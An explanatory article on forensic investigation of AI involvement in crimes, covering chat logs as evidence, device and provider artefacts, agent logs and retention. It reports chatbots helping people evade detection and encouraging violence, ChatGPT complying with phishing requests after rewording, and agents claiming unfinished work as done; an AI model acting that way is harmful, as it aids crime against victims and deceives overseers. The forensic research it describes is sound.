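# Forensic investigation of AI involvement in attacks and crimes

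## What does it mean to say that an AI was involved in a crime?

Forensic investigation of AI involvement means finding out, after an attack or crime, what an AI system contributed to it. The term doesn't cover detectives' own use of AI, such as to match faces or sort seized files. The person asking may be a detective with a suspect's phone, an employee of the company that runs the AI, a reporter or a judge. The work is fairly new. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched public records and local news for their Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot conversations. The true number is hard to know because police and civil litigants don't have to present in court everything they collect.

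"Involved" is a loose word. It can cover merely providing the platform for a conversation, and in that sense a telephone company is involved in every threat made by phone. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026) classes the use of such conversations in court as an AI incident because ChatGPT is "explicitly involved" as the platform where people had them.

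### Why a conversation leaves a record

When a user types a message to a chatbot, the app sends it to a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce replies. The model runs on the computers of the provider, the company that operates the AI system and holds its account records.

The model may keep nothing from one message to the next, although the user does not see this. Anthropic, which provides the chatbot Claude, states in its developer documentation that its interface for programmers is "stateless" by default, which means that each request has to contain the whole conversation so far. A conversation can therefore continue only if some machine keeps a copy. The provider usually keeps one as a chat log, which stores the user's messages and the AI's replies with times and account data. The user's phone or laptop may also hold traces of the conversation.

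An AI agent is the same kind of model with tools attached, so that it can run commands, open web pages or send messages. The model produces an instruction, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the conversation, and the model produces the next instruction. A full record of an agent's session therefore includes the actions it took as well as the text it wrote.

Files from a developer who has built a product on someone else's model need more care than the provider's own logs, because a line under the AI's name in such a file does not prove that the AI produced it. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, developers can write Claude's earlier replies themselves in the conversation history they send.

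Investigators like chat logs because people explain themselves in them. Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that a log contains the user's question, its background and the back-and-forth, so nobody has to guess at the user's intentions. A list of web searches gives much less context. But most of the detail in a chat log is about the user, and an investigator can easily mistake thirty pages of a suspect's thoughts for evidence of what the AI did.

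### Five claims under one headline

On New Year's Day 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Many readers learned of it from headlines such as Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). MPR News (2025) reported that the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier case on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI, which provides ChatGPT, responded in a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database that the chatbot had given "information already publicly available on the internet" and warnings against illegal activities.

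This sounds like a dispute, yet both statements can be true. McMahill was talking about whether Livelsberger got help from the answers. OpenAI's reply concerned whether he could have found the same things elsewhere. At least five claims fit under "used ChatGPT to plan", each stronger than the one before it:

1. The person used an AI. This needs an account, an app or a browser trace that belongs to the person, plus some reason to think that he or she was the one typing. A shared phone or a borrowed login can spoil it.
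2. The person asked the AI about the crime. This needs the text of the messages and their times. Vague questions are the difficulty, since a question about guns may have nothing to do with any offence.
3. The AI gave a usable answer. This needs the replies in full, and someone who knows the subject well enough to judge them. A refusal doesn't count, and neither does an answer that is wrong or too general to do anything with.
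4. The person acted on the answer. This needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a purchase or a file, which came after the answer and matches it. A match in some odd detail is worth far more than a match in something anyone would have done.
5. The answer made a difference to the outcome. This needs a comparison with the next-best source of help, and the size of the difference is the counterfactual uplift. No chat log contains it.

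General tests of chatbots bear on only one of these. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as users interested in violence. Eight of ten popular chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. This is decent evidence that usable answers were available at the time, but it can't establish that a particular attacker received one or used it.

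### The parts an AI can play

What counts as good evidence also depends on the AI's role. In the simplest role, the AI is a source of information. It answers the person's questions, and the person does everything else alone. In most of the public argument over the Las Vegas case, people describe ChatGPT this way.

An AI acting as a planner helps someone put the steps of a crime together, often over a long time. Security Management cites an analysis of a Finnish case from May 2025 in which a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and an operational plan with a chatbot, then stabbed three classmates. In such a case, each reply may look minor on its own, so an investigator who searches the log for one incriminating answer could miss the help.

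An AI can also encourage a crime. In the same tests, Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, actively encouraged violence seven times. The family of a child wounded by the Tumbler Ridge shooter in Canada in February 2026 similarly alleges in its lawsuit that ChatGPT acted as the shooter's confidant and ally. The five claims are hard to apply to encouragement because investigators have no piece of information to trace from the chat to the crime. This makes it very hard to tell whether the person acted on the reply or on a wish they already had.

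An AI can also carry out steps of a crime itself. Australian police allege that a chatbot helped a Sydney man write code and gave him "coaching" in a breach of court data, according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). If the man ran the code himself, he used the AI to make a tool. If an AI agent had run it, the agent would have carried out that step, and investigators would mostly not need to establish whether a person acted on the AI's output, because the agent would have done so directly.

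An AI can help conceal a crime before or after it happens. Levenson, in *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*, describes a Florida affidavit about the killing of two graduate students. Prosecutors allege that days before the students went missing, a roommate of one of them asked ChatGPT what happens if someone puts a human in a garbage bag and throws it in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he then asked, "How would they find out." He faces two murder charges and had entered no plea when Levenson wrote. His questions look like a search for help in hiding a crime. The reply about the bag, as the affidavit describes it, gave him nothing useful, but the questions are still evidence of what he had in mind.

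Sometimes an AI's only involvement is that its chat logs contain evidence of the user's state of mind. At the trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht over the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, jurors heard that months earlier he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city in flames. He had cursed at the chatbot when it objected that the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). Such evidence can help show motive even if ChatGPT didn't help with anything. His lawyer, Steve Haney, said that chat logs are "neither a confession nor a crime scene" and that the government wanted jurors to infer a man's thoughts from what he typed.

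The first jury deadlocked, with ten jurors for not guilty (Ding and Weber, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, 2026). A second jury convicted Rinderknecht in November (CBS News, *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*, 2026). Neither result shows how much weight the jurors gave to the images.

### Seventeen cars in Missouri

A small case helps distinguish the five claims. Early on August 28, 2025, Ryan Schaefer, a student at Missouri State University, damaged 17 vehicles in a campus parking lot in Springfield. The radio station 97X, citing court documents, reported that the police had substantial evidence besides the chatbot. A witness identified him from photographs and said he had admitted to smashing a windshield. His shoes matched prints on several of the cars, and phone records placed him at the lot.

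When officers questioned him a month later, he denied involvement but let them search his phone. They found a ChatGPT conversation that began at around 3:47 a.m., about ten minutes after the damage ended. In it he described smashing cars and asked whether he could go to jail. He also wrote, "Is there any way they could know it was me," according to the police report quoted by Waldvogel and De Vynck. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

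The evidence that Schaefer used an AI is about as strong as such evidence gets. The conversation was on his own phone, and one of the replies addresses him as Ryan. Location data put the phone near the lot at 2:49 a.m. and near his apartment at 4:04, according to a local report quoted in Above the Law's *Arrested Man Learns ChatGPT Isn't His Lawyer So Much As It's Evidence* (2025). His own messages clearly show that he asked about the crime.

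The police documents differ on whether he got a usable answer. In the probable cause statement, which gives the police's grounds for the charge, ChatGPT urged him to "seek help". The police report quoted him at length but summed up the replies as "tips about the potential outcome of getting caught". The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes court and police documents, reported this difference, and *Chat GPT gives tips on how to get away with college vandalism* (Mark, 2026) reposted the opening of its article.

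The full 30-page log came out in September 2026. *'Don't Admit Anything': ChatGPT Gave Vandal 'Damage Control' Tips* (Tech Times UK, 2026) quotes from it. ChatGPT first told Schaefer that smashing strangers' windshields was serious, then moved on to "damage control" and repeatedly advised him on how to make it less likely that anyone would connect him with the cars. For most of a year, the public version of the case had left out ChatGPT's replies, which matter most for judging the AI. The omission may be innocent, since the police were building a case against Schaefer and needed his words for that.

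The evidence on whether he acted on ChatGPT's advice is limited and mixed. His denial is consistent with the advice, but suspects also deny things without being advised to. He also handed over his phone and password, although the advice had included a warning that messages can become evidence.

The strongest claim depends on which outcome is at issue. This conversation cannot have caused the damage, because it began after the damage was done. An earlier conversation could have played some part, but none of the published accounts mentions one. This conversation could have helped him escape detection, but it didn't. If anything, it helped the police, who arrested him based on what he had typed, several days after the search.

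### Who investigates, and what they want from the answer

The Springfield police and the reporters read the same log for different ends, and the same goes for everyone else who does this work.

Police look for chatbot transcripts on users' devices first. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, many of the transcripts in the Washington Post's review came from users' own devices, and providers had gone to the police in only a handful of instances. "Most people consent" to a search of their phone, Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck. Police can also request data from the provider. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. Police normally focus on the suspect, but prosecutors can also investigate the provider, as Florida's attorney general did over the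 Florida State University shooting, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

Providers' threat teams, who look for misuse, can see an account's whole history, including any warnings or bans. They can't see the physical evidence or what the suspect asked a competitor's chatbot. They are the best placed to judge their own chatbot's replies, but their employer has the most to lose from the judgment. Lawyers on both sides of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits choose their excerpts. OpenAI has stressed that the shooter may have used other chatbots too (Mekelburg, 2026, *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots*). The other side says her logs show that ChatGPT helped her avoid detection (ABC News, 2026, *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing*).

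Security responders are the technicians an organisation calls in after someone breaks into its computers. They work with the files and network records that the intruder left on the victim's systems. Any conversation the intruder had with an AI is normally stored elsewhere, so responders often have to infer the use of AI from the style of the code or the speed of the attack. Their aim is to remove the intruder, but some also sell protection against AI-driven attacks, which gives them a reason to find that AI was involved.

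Journalists depend on what other people release or leak. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that Mother Jones, an American magazine, did not disclose its sources when it published what it said were the shooter's chats. Readers cannot tell what such an account leaves out. Reporters do pay attention to the chatbot's replies, which the police in Missouri had little use for. But they also have an interest in putting ChatGPT in a headline, and less reason to report a case where a student asked a chatbot for help and it made no difference.

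A court considers what the parties present and decides the question they bring, usually guilt or liability, so it may never examine the AI's role. Schaefer's guilty plea settled his case without anyone having to decide how much ChatGPT's advice had helped him. Coroners, who investigate deaths, have a broader remit in one respect, because they ask how a death came about without putting anyone on trial. An AI's contribution can be part of that question even when no one has committed a crime.

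## Where does AI use leave traces, and how are they recovered?

Police easily recovered Ryan Schaefer's conversation because he had not deleted it and gave them his password. Investigators often lack these advantages, so they need to know where else a copy might be.

An examiner can look for traces on the user's device, in the user's AI account, on the provider's servers and in network records, though some of these hold much more than others.

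### The phone or computer

The examiner first makes a bit-by-bit copy of the disk, called an image, and works on the copy so the original doesn't change. If the computer is still on, the examiner may also copy its working memory, which empties when the power goes off.

In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) tested what these methods recover. Acting as the suspect on a single Windows 11 computer, they asked ChatGPT for a phishing email from an invented bank, a changed name on a picture of a credit card, and changes to an employee's record. ChatGPT refused the first two requests and complied after they reworded them. They then deleted ChatGPT and compared copies of the memory from before and after.

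Text from the email was in memory both times, as long as nobody had restarted the computer. The registry, a database where Windows keeps its settings, still contained entries for ChatGPT after the deletion and a power-off. The disk image yielded log files, prompt history and a timeline of when files appeared. The registry entries are the most durable of these traces but the least informative. They show that someone installed ChatGPT, which is some evidence that the person used an AI, but they contain no conversation.

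The study by Kankanamge and colleagues does not make clear what happens when a suspect deletes a chat, because they describe the deletion in one place as removing chats and in another as removing the application. Uninstalling the application leaves the conversations in the user's account. They also do not report what share of the messages they recovered, and they did not test encrypted disks.

Text may be easier to read on phones. According to *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps* (2025), ChatGPT's phone app stores conversation history in plain text. Getting into the phone is the hard part, and laboratory studies can skip it. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026), for example, studied AI companion apps on a "rooted" Android emulator, a simulated phone that gives the researcher full control of the system. Police have far less access to a seized phone when they don't know the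 passcode.

If the suspect used a chatbot's website, the browser history may show when. The browser's databases and caches for individual sites can also contain pieces of a conversation. Clearing the browsing data doesn't always destroy these at once, because the browser may mark a record as deleted and overwrite it later. Private browsing leaves less on the disk, so Kosmas (2025), in *Scrutinizing A Web-Based LLM in Private Browsing Mode*, examined the computer's memory instead.

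*Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude in various environments and proposed a common framework for collecting their device artefacts, the traces that AI use leaves on a phone or computer. According to *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025), this comparison identified artefacts that are shared across the services and help show what a user did and intended. Such a framework should stay useful longer than a list of file locations, since developers can move the files when they update an app.

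### The account and the provider's servers

An examiner with the user's consent or other lawful access can also open the account, where conversations from all the user's devices normally appear together. Many chatbots let users export their data. ChatGPT's export contains the conversations twice, as a readable web page and as a structured data file. Kankanamge and colleagues compared the two and found extra timestamps and details of shared files, which they suggest could lead to other suspects.

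Exported chat histories can be incomplete. Custody Design's *Save Your LLM Chat History Across Platforms* warns that ChatGPT's export does not include deleted or temporary chats. Krausality's *I Tried Exporting My Gemini Chats* (2025) describes Gemini's export in July 2025 as a flat list of single questions and answers, with nothing to mark which conversation each pair came from. An examiner can group the pairs by time, but this is guesswork. A follow-up such as "and what if it's dark?" means little without the exchange before it, so a wrong grouping could change what the suspect seems to have been asking.

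The provider's copy of the chats is usually better than the one on the device, because it comes with account data that the device may lack and may still include chats the user has deleted, depending on the provider's retention rules. Police generally need a legal order to get it. They can also start with prompts they already have and ask the provider who wrote them. *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant of this kind to OpenAI.

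Some business account logs exist only if the customer switched them on before the incident. Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026) reports on a new guide to what OpenAI's business and developer platforms log, what an organisation has to enable beforehand and how quickly the data expires. There is still no settled view of what providers should hand over. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, wants forensic specialists to help define what makes an AI record useful as evidence, and lists how providers disclose data among the subjects that need research.

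Sometimes the provider has little to disclose. Many chat programs reach a provider's model through an API key, a password-like code sent with each request. According to Jeong and colleagues, these requests are usually stateless, so the program stores the conversation on the user's machine and the provider typically keeps no copy, although some interfaces retain limited logs. The device may then be the best source of evidence, even though the model ran elsewhere. The key is also worth recovering, including from malware that calls a model, because investigators can ask the provider for any data linked to it.

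### Network records

Kankanamge and colleagues also recorded the computer's network traffic with the program Wireshark. They saw the computer look up a chatgpt.com address and then exchange data with it. Such records can show which machine contacted ChatGPT and when, but they normally can't show what anyone asked, because the content is encrypted.

Wireshark also captures only traffic sent after someone starts it. For a conversation last month, the examiner depends on logs that an employer or internet company happened to keep. The domain name that was looked up is the most useful thing in those logs, because the IP address alone may only lead to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and also appeared in the researchers' capture.

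### Models on the user's own machine

Some users download a model, which is a large file, and run it on their own computer or phone instead of sending messages to a provider. No provider's threat team can then notice the user, and no company holds a chat log that police could request, so investigators can recover any record of the chats only from the device.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models this way. He installed each on clean Windows and Linux virtual machines and compared disk images from before and after. He then ran a script of ten prompts, shut the machine down normally and searched the disk.

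He recovered all ten prompts and their replies from LM Studio, which has a chat window much like ChatGPT's, along with the times and the name of the model. Ollama's history file contained every prompt he had typed at the command line, but no replies and no prompts sent through other programs. He recovered the llama.cpp prompts he had typed in the command that started the program, because the operating system keeps a history of commands. When he chatted with llama.cpp interactively, he recovered nothing from the disk.

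Without the replies, Ollama's history file could help show that someone asked about a crime, but it could not show that the AI gave a usable answer.

Jeong and colleagues had already tested what remains after a user deletes data. On a Windows 11 computer, they held 100 chats in each of several apps, deleted 50 through the app's own interface and counted how many they could recover with LangurTrace, a tool they wrote for this. They also deleted uploaded files, and deleted five of ten downloaded models to see whether a record of the download remained. A dash in the table marks a combination with no reported result.

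| App | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered | Deleted models still on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | – | 5 of 5 |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | – |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | – | 0 of 5 |

Whether a deleted chat can be recovered depends on design choices that probably had nothing to do with forensics. Jan's activity log is detailed enough to include the conversations, and deleting a chat leaves the log intact. Chatbox makes backups at irregular intervals, so a deleted chat survives if it was backed up before it was deleted.

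The zeros may understate how much can be recovered. Murtuza considers deleted LM Studio chats highly recoverable from disk space that the system has marked as free but not yet overwritten. Jeong and colleagues didn't search that space, memory, or the snapshots that Windows keeps of older files.

Murtuza also suggests that the choice of program can indicate a suspect's technical skill and whether they were thinking about forensics. It may be some guide to skill, but it is poor evidence of a wish to hide something, because many hobbyists and programmers use llama.cpp for ordinary reasons.

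A phone's memory may hold conversations that investigators can't recover from its disk. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues examined ten Android apps that run models on the phone. They found that an app may stop using a deleted conversation without wiping it from memory. The text remains as tokens, the numbers a model uses for words and parts of words. Across 60 combinations of app, model and settings, they recovered all the tokens in the active context window, the stretch of conversation the model can take into account at once. They also recovered some older text from outside that window.

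This works only if the app is still running when the police seize the phone. The examiner also needs the exact model file, because the same number can stand for a different word in another model.

Xu and colleagues also load the recovered conversation back into the model so that an investigator can ask it further questions. They argue that its answers can count as credible evidence, which seems too strong. The recovered tokens are a record of what the suspect and the model wrote, but an answer to a new question is new text, and the model has no information about the suspect's plans beyond what is in the conversation. An investigator could use the answers to find relevant passages in the conversation, and then treat those passages as the evidence.

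### What an agent's logs add

A coding agent's log may record a user's request to change a program, the model's instruction to open a file (a tool call), the file's contents, the edit to the file, and the command that ran the edited program.

These logs are often on the user's own disk. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* lists where a forensic tool can find the session files of coding agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The tool doesn't decrypt some newer conversation files on Macs.

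A tool call in an agent's log shows that the model generated a command, but not that the command ran. The software may have blocked it, or the user may have declined to approve it, so the examiner also needs the logged result. A closing message that the job is finished is even weaker evidence, since such messages sometimes describe work that wasn't done. The best confirmation comes from outside the log, such as a changed file with a matching timestamp or an entry on the server that the agent contacted.

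The logs can be very long, so researchers have tried having models read them. EAI's *When AI Investigates AI* describes a test of how well 12 models could recognise compromised agent tasks and rebuild the timeline in 1,046 simulated attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured the critical details with 86 percent accuracy. Current models would probably do better, but someone would still have to check the timeline against the log before relying on it in court.

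### Showing that a log is genuine and whose it is

Courts want proof that a digital record is authentic and unaltered. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) cites Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence and similar provisions in Indian law.

Showing that the evidence hasn't changed since the police took the device is routine. The examiner runs the disk image through a formula that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and if a single character in the image has changed, the hash will almost certainly be different. Kankanamge and colleagues computed two kinds, MD5 and SHA-256. SHA-256 is the more reliable check, because people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The examiner also keeps a chain of custody, a written record of everyone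 who handled the evidence, when they had it and what they did with it.

None of this shows that the file was genuine when the police got it. LM Studio, for example, keeps chats in ordinary text files that the computer's owner could edit, and a hash taken after an edit will still match the edited file.

Comparing the device's copy with the provider's is a much better test. If both contain the same messages with the same identifiers and times, a forger would have had to change both. A mismatch doesn't prove forgery, because the suspect may have deleted the missing message from the phone or typed it on a laptop. Time zones also cause false mismatches. Schaefer's conversation began at around 3:47 a.m. in Missouri, and an examiner who mistook universal time for local time would put it at 8:47, hours after the damage instead of ten minutes. A local model has no provider's copy, so the examiner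 has to compare the chat with the app's other logs and the operating system's record of when the program ran.

Even when a chat log is genuine, investigators still have to show who wrote the messages. The provider can supply the email address or phone number behind the account and the internet addresses used to log in. An internet address usually identifies a connection, which a whole household may share, or a privacy service that hides the user's real address. The link to a suspect is stronger if the provider's records also match a particular device and other evidence shows that the suspect had it at the time. The messages may also contain details that few other people would know. In Schaefer's case, the phone, the name in the chat and the location data all matched.

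A screenshot of a chatbot conversation shows a few messages without the account data or the rest of the conversation, and anyone with basic skills can change the text on a web page before taking the picture. Even an unaltered screenshot can mislead, because the user may have told the chatbot earlier to play a character or repeat a sentence. A screenshot can still be a good lead, since it gives investigators a reason to look for the original conversation and ask the provider to preserve it.

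### Recording which model replied

The log should also identify the exact model version. Providers update their models and safeguards, sometimes under the same product name, so a question that gets a refusal today may have got an answer on the day of the crime. Investigators can put the suspect's questions to the AI again to see how it answers, but they need the same version for a fair test. Even then, the same question can produce different replies, so one matching answer or one refusal proves little.

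Some programs make it easy to identify the model that was used. Chatbox records the model's name with each reply, and if the model ran locally, the examiner can keep the model file and run it years later. Other services don't tell the user which model they run on. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies how to identify the model behind an anonymous chatbot, such as one operated by a scammer, without access to the model's internals.

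The examiner also needs the instructions that accompany the conversation. An app's developer can add text that the user never sees, and the app may reformat a message before the model receives it. Murtuza points out that LM Studio can display the final prompt sent to the model, which may differ from the chat history. The program doesn't save what it displays there unless the user tells it to.

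## How long do AI companies keep conversations?

How long a provider keeps its copy of a conversation depends mostly on the user. OpenAI and Anthropic keep an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, so a suspect who never deletes chats may leave years of logs. Retention, the time a provider keeps chat logs before deleting them, matters once the user has deleted a chat or chosen a setting that deletes it automatically.

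### The published schedules

The table gives the main retention periods for three chatbots in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The period for Claude's temporary chats comes from Anthropic's page for business customers. A safety score is an automated classifier's rating of how likely a chat is to break the provider's rules.

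| Record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Depends on Google's general deletion rules |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours |
| Chat flagged for misuse | Longer if security requires it, no stated limit | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 years if a human reviewed it |
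| Safety score | No separate period stated | Up to 7 years | No separate period stated |

OpenAI schedules deleted chats for removal within 30 days. Because that is a maximum, a chat may already be gone if police wait three weeks.

Some text remains after a user deletes a chat, but it is of little use to a detective because nobody can look it up under a suspect's name. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them, but it disconnects them from the account before outside reviewers see them. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user has agreed to their use in training.

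AI companies can hold much less data from business customers. Google lets an organisation's administrators decide how long to keep Gemini conversations. OpenAI keeps logs from developers who build products on its models for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. Developers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the replies. If a criminal used an app covered by zero data retention, the only copies of the conversation would be any that the developer kept and any on the device.

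Anthropic stopped allowing zero retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it now keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. A spying campaign, for example, may look like ordinary programming until someone sees the requests together. OpenAI is instead testing a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal while the customer keeps zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

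### The order to keep deleted chats

From May to September 2025, a court order overrode much of OpenAI's deletion schedule. The New York Times, which had sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers claimed that ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, and they wanted chat logs as evidence. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get articles without paying were especially likely to delete their chats.

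Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. At a hearing in January 2025, she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this voluntarily. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where users had requested deletion or privacy laws required it.

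OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to set the order aside. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the tens of billions of chats it had kept. It also said compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to hundreds of millions of users. Stein refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

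Detectives could say the same of people who plan crimes. It's a reasonable guess, but the public can't yet check it from the case. OpenAI searched some of its recent logs in a court-ordered exercise on the deletions, but the results are redacted in the public copy of a later motion by the publishers.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most developers, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers or anyone with zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Many users were angry to learn of it. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* quotes a post, viewed more than a million times, by a user who had just discovered that "deleted" chats still existed. Wang told the parties that the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to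 Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

In October, OpenAI and the news outlets agreed to end the chat-preservation order as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving output from certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist. OpenAI says it can use the saved data only to meet legal obligations, which might include complying with a criminal warrant.

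OpenAI says its store of preserved chats begins in April, although the preservation order came in mid-May. This is probably because chats deleted in the 30 days before the order were still on its systems. A preservation order cannot recover chats deleted earlier than that.

It is unclear how fully OpenAI complied. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that the company kept deleting chats after the order. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that in early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

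### Twenty million sampled chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. OpenAI said this was hard because it compresses older logs and can then search them only by a few details, such as the date. It said it would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentioned The New York Times. The publishers now dispute this and say that OpenAI had large searchable collections all along.

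If OpenAI is right, a chat's age matters to investigators even when nobody has deleted it. Police who know the suspect's account can ask for its chats. But if they have only a sentence from a prompt and want to know who typed it, they would probably do much better in the first 30 days, while the logs are still in searchable tables.

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. They then asked for all 20 million in full, with names and other identifiers removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to their works, which would be about 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample.

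Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all of them, partly because chats unrelated to the news could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* reports that he held users' privacy interest to be weaker than that of people whose calls were secretly recorded, because users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily. It says he also relied on the size of the sample, the removal of identifiers and a court order restricting who could see the logs.

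Removing identifiers from chat logs only partly protects users' privacy. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private without the person's name. But OpenAI removed much more from the logs it produced in December 2025, making more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

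A criminal investigator would find redacted logs even less useful than the publishers did. The publishers were looking for copied articles, so they didn't need to know who the user was, but a detective needs the names, places and dates that redaction removes.

### The case for and against keeping more

Long retention would help investigators most when an AI helped plan an attack over several months, as in the Finnish stabbing case. If users can delete their early chats, an attacker can remove evidence of that planning. A full log can also help a suspect or a provider, for instance by showing that the chatbot refused a request or that an alarming question was research for a novel.

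Providers can't know in advance whose chats will matter to an investigation, so they would have to keep everyone's. People's chats could then be disclosed in legal cases that have nothing to do with them. OpenAI's report on government requests lists 75 demands for chat content in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. Over the same months, the copyright lawsuit led it to prepare 20 million chats for the publishers' lawyers, nearly all from people with no connection to the dispute. Deleting chats also protects them from thieves who later break into a provider's systems.

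Data-protection law also limits retention. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary for specified purposes. A provider could argue that investigating misuse is such a purpose, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping everyone's deleted chats on the grounds that a few users might turn out to be criminals.

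People may also stop asking for help if their conversations are kept. OpenAI told Stein that users "feel more free to use ChatGPT" when they control what it keeps, though it cited no study. Someone who wants to ask about abuse, an illness or violent thoughts might plausibly hold back. People posted angrily about the 2025 order, but their posts don't show whether anyone stopped asking sensitive questions.

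Investigators can argue that providers already keep most chats, since most users have no reason to delete them, and that who can read the chats matters more than whether they are stored. Anthropic tries to limit access to the conversations it retains from its strongest models. By default no employee can read them, only a few approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. These controls reduce snooping by staff, but they can't stop a court from ordering disclosure. Anthropic says it retains chats to spot patterns across many requests, which is a reason to keep them for weeks but not for years.

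### Keeping less, but enough

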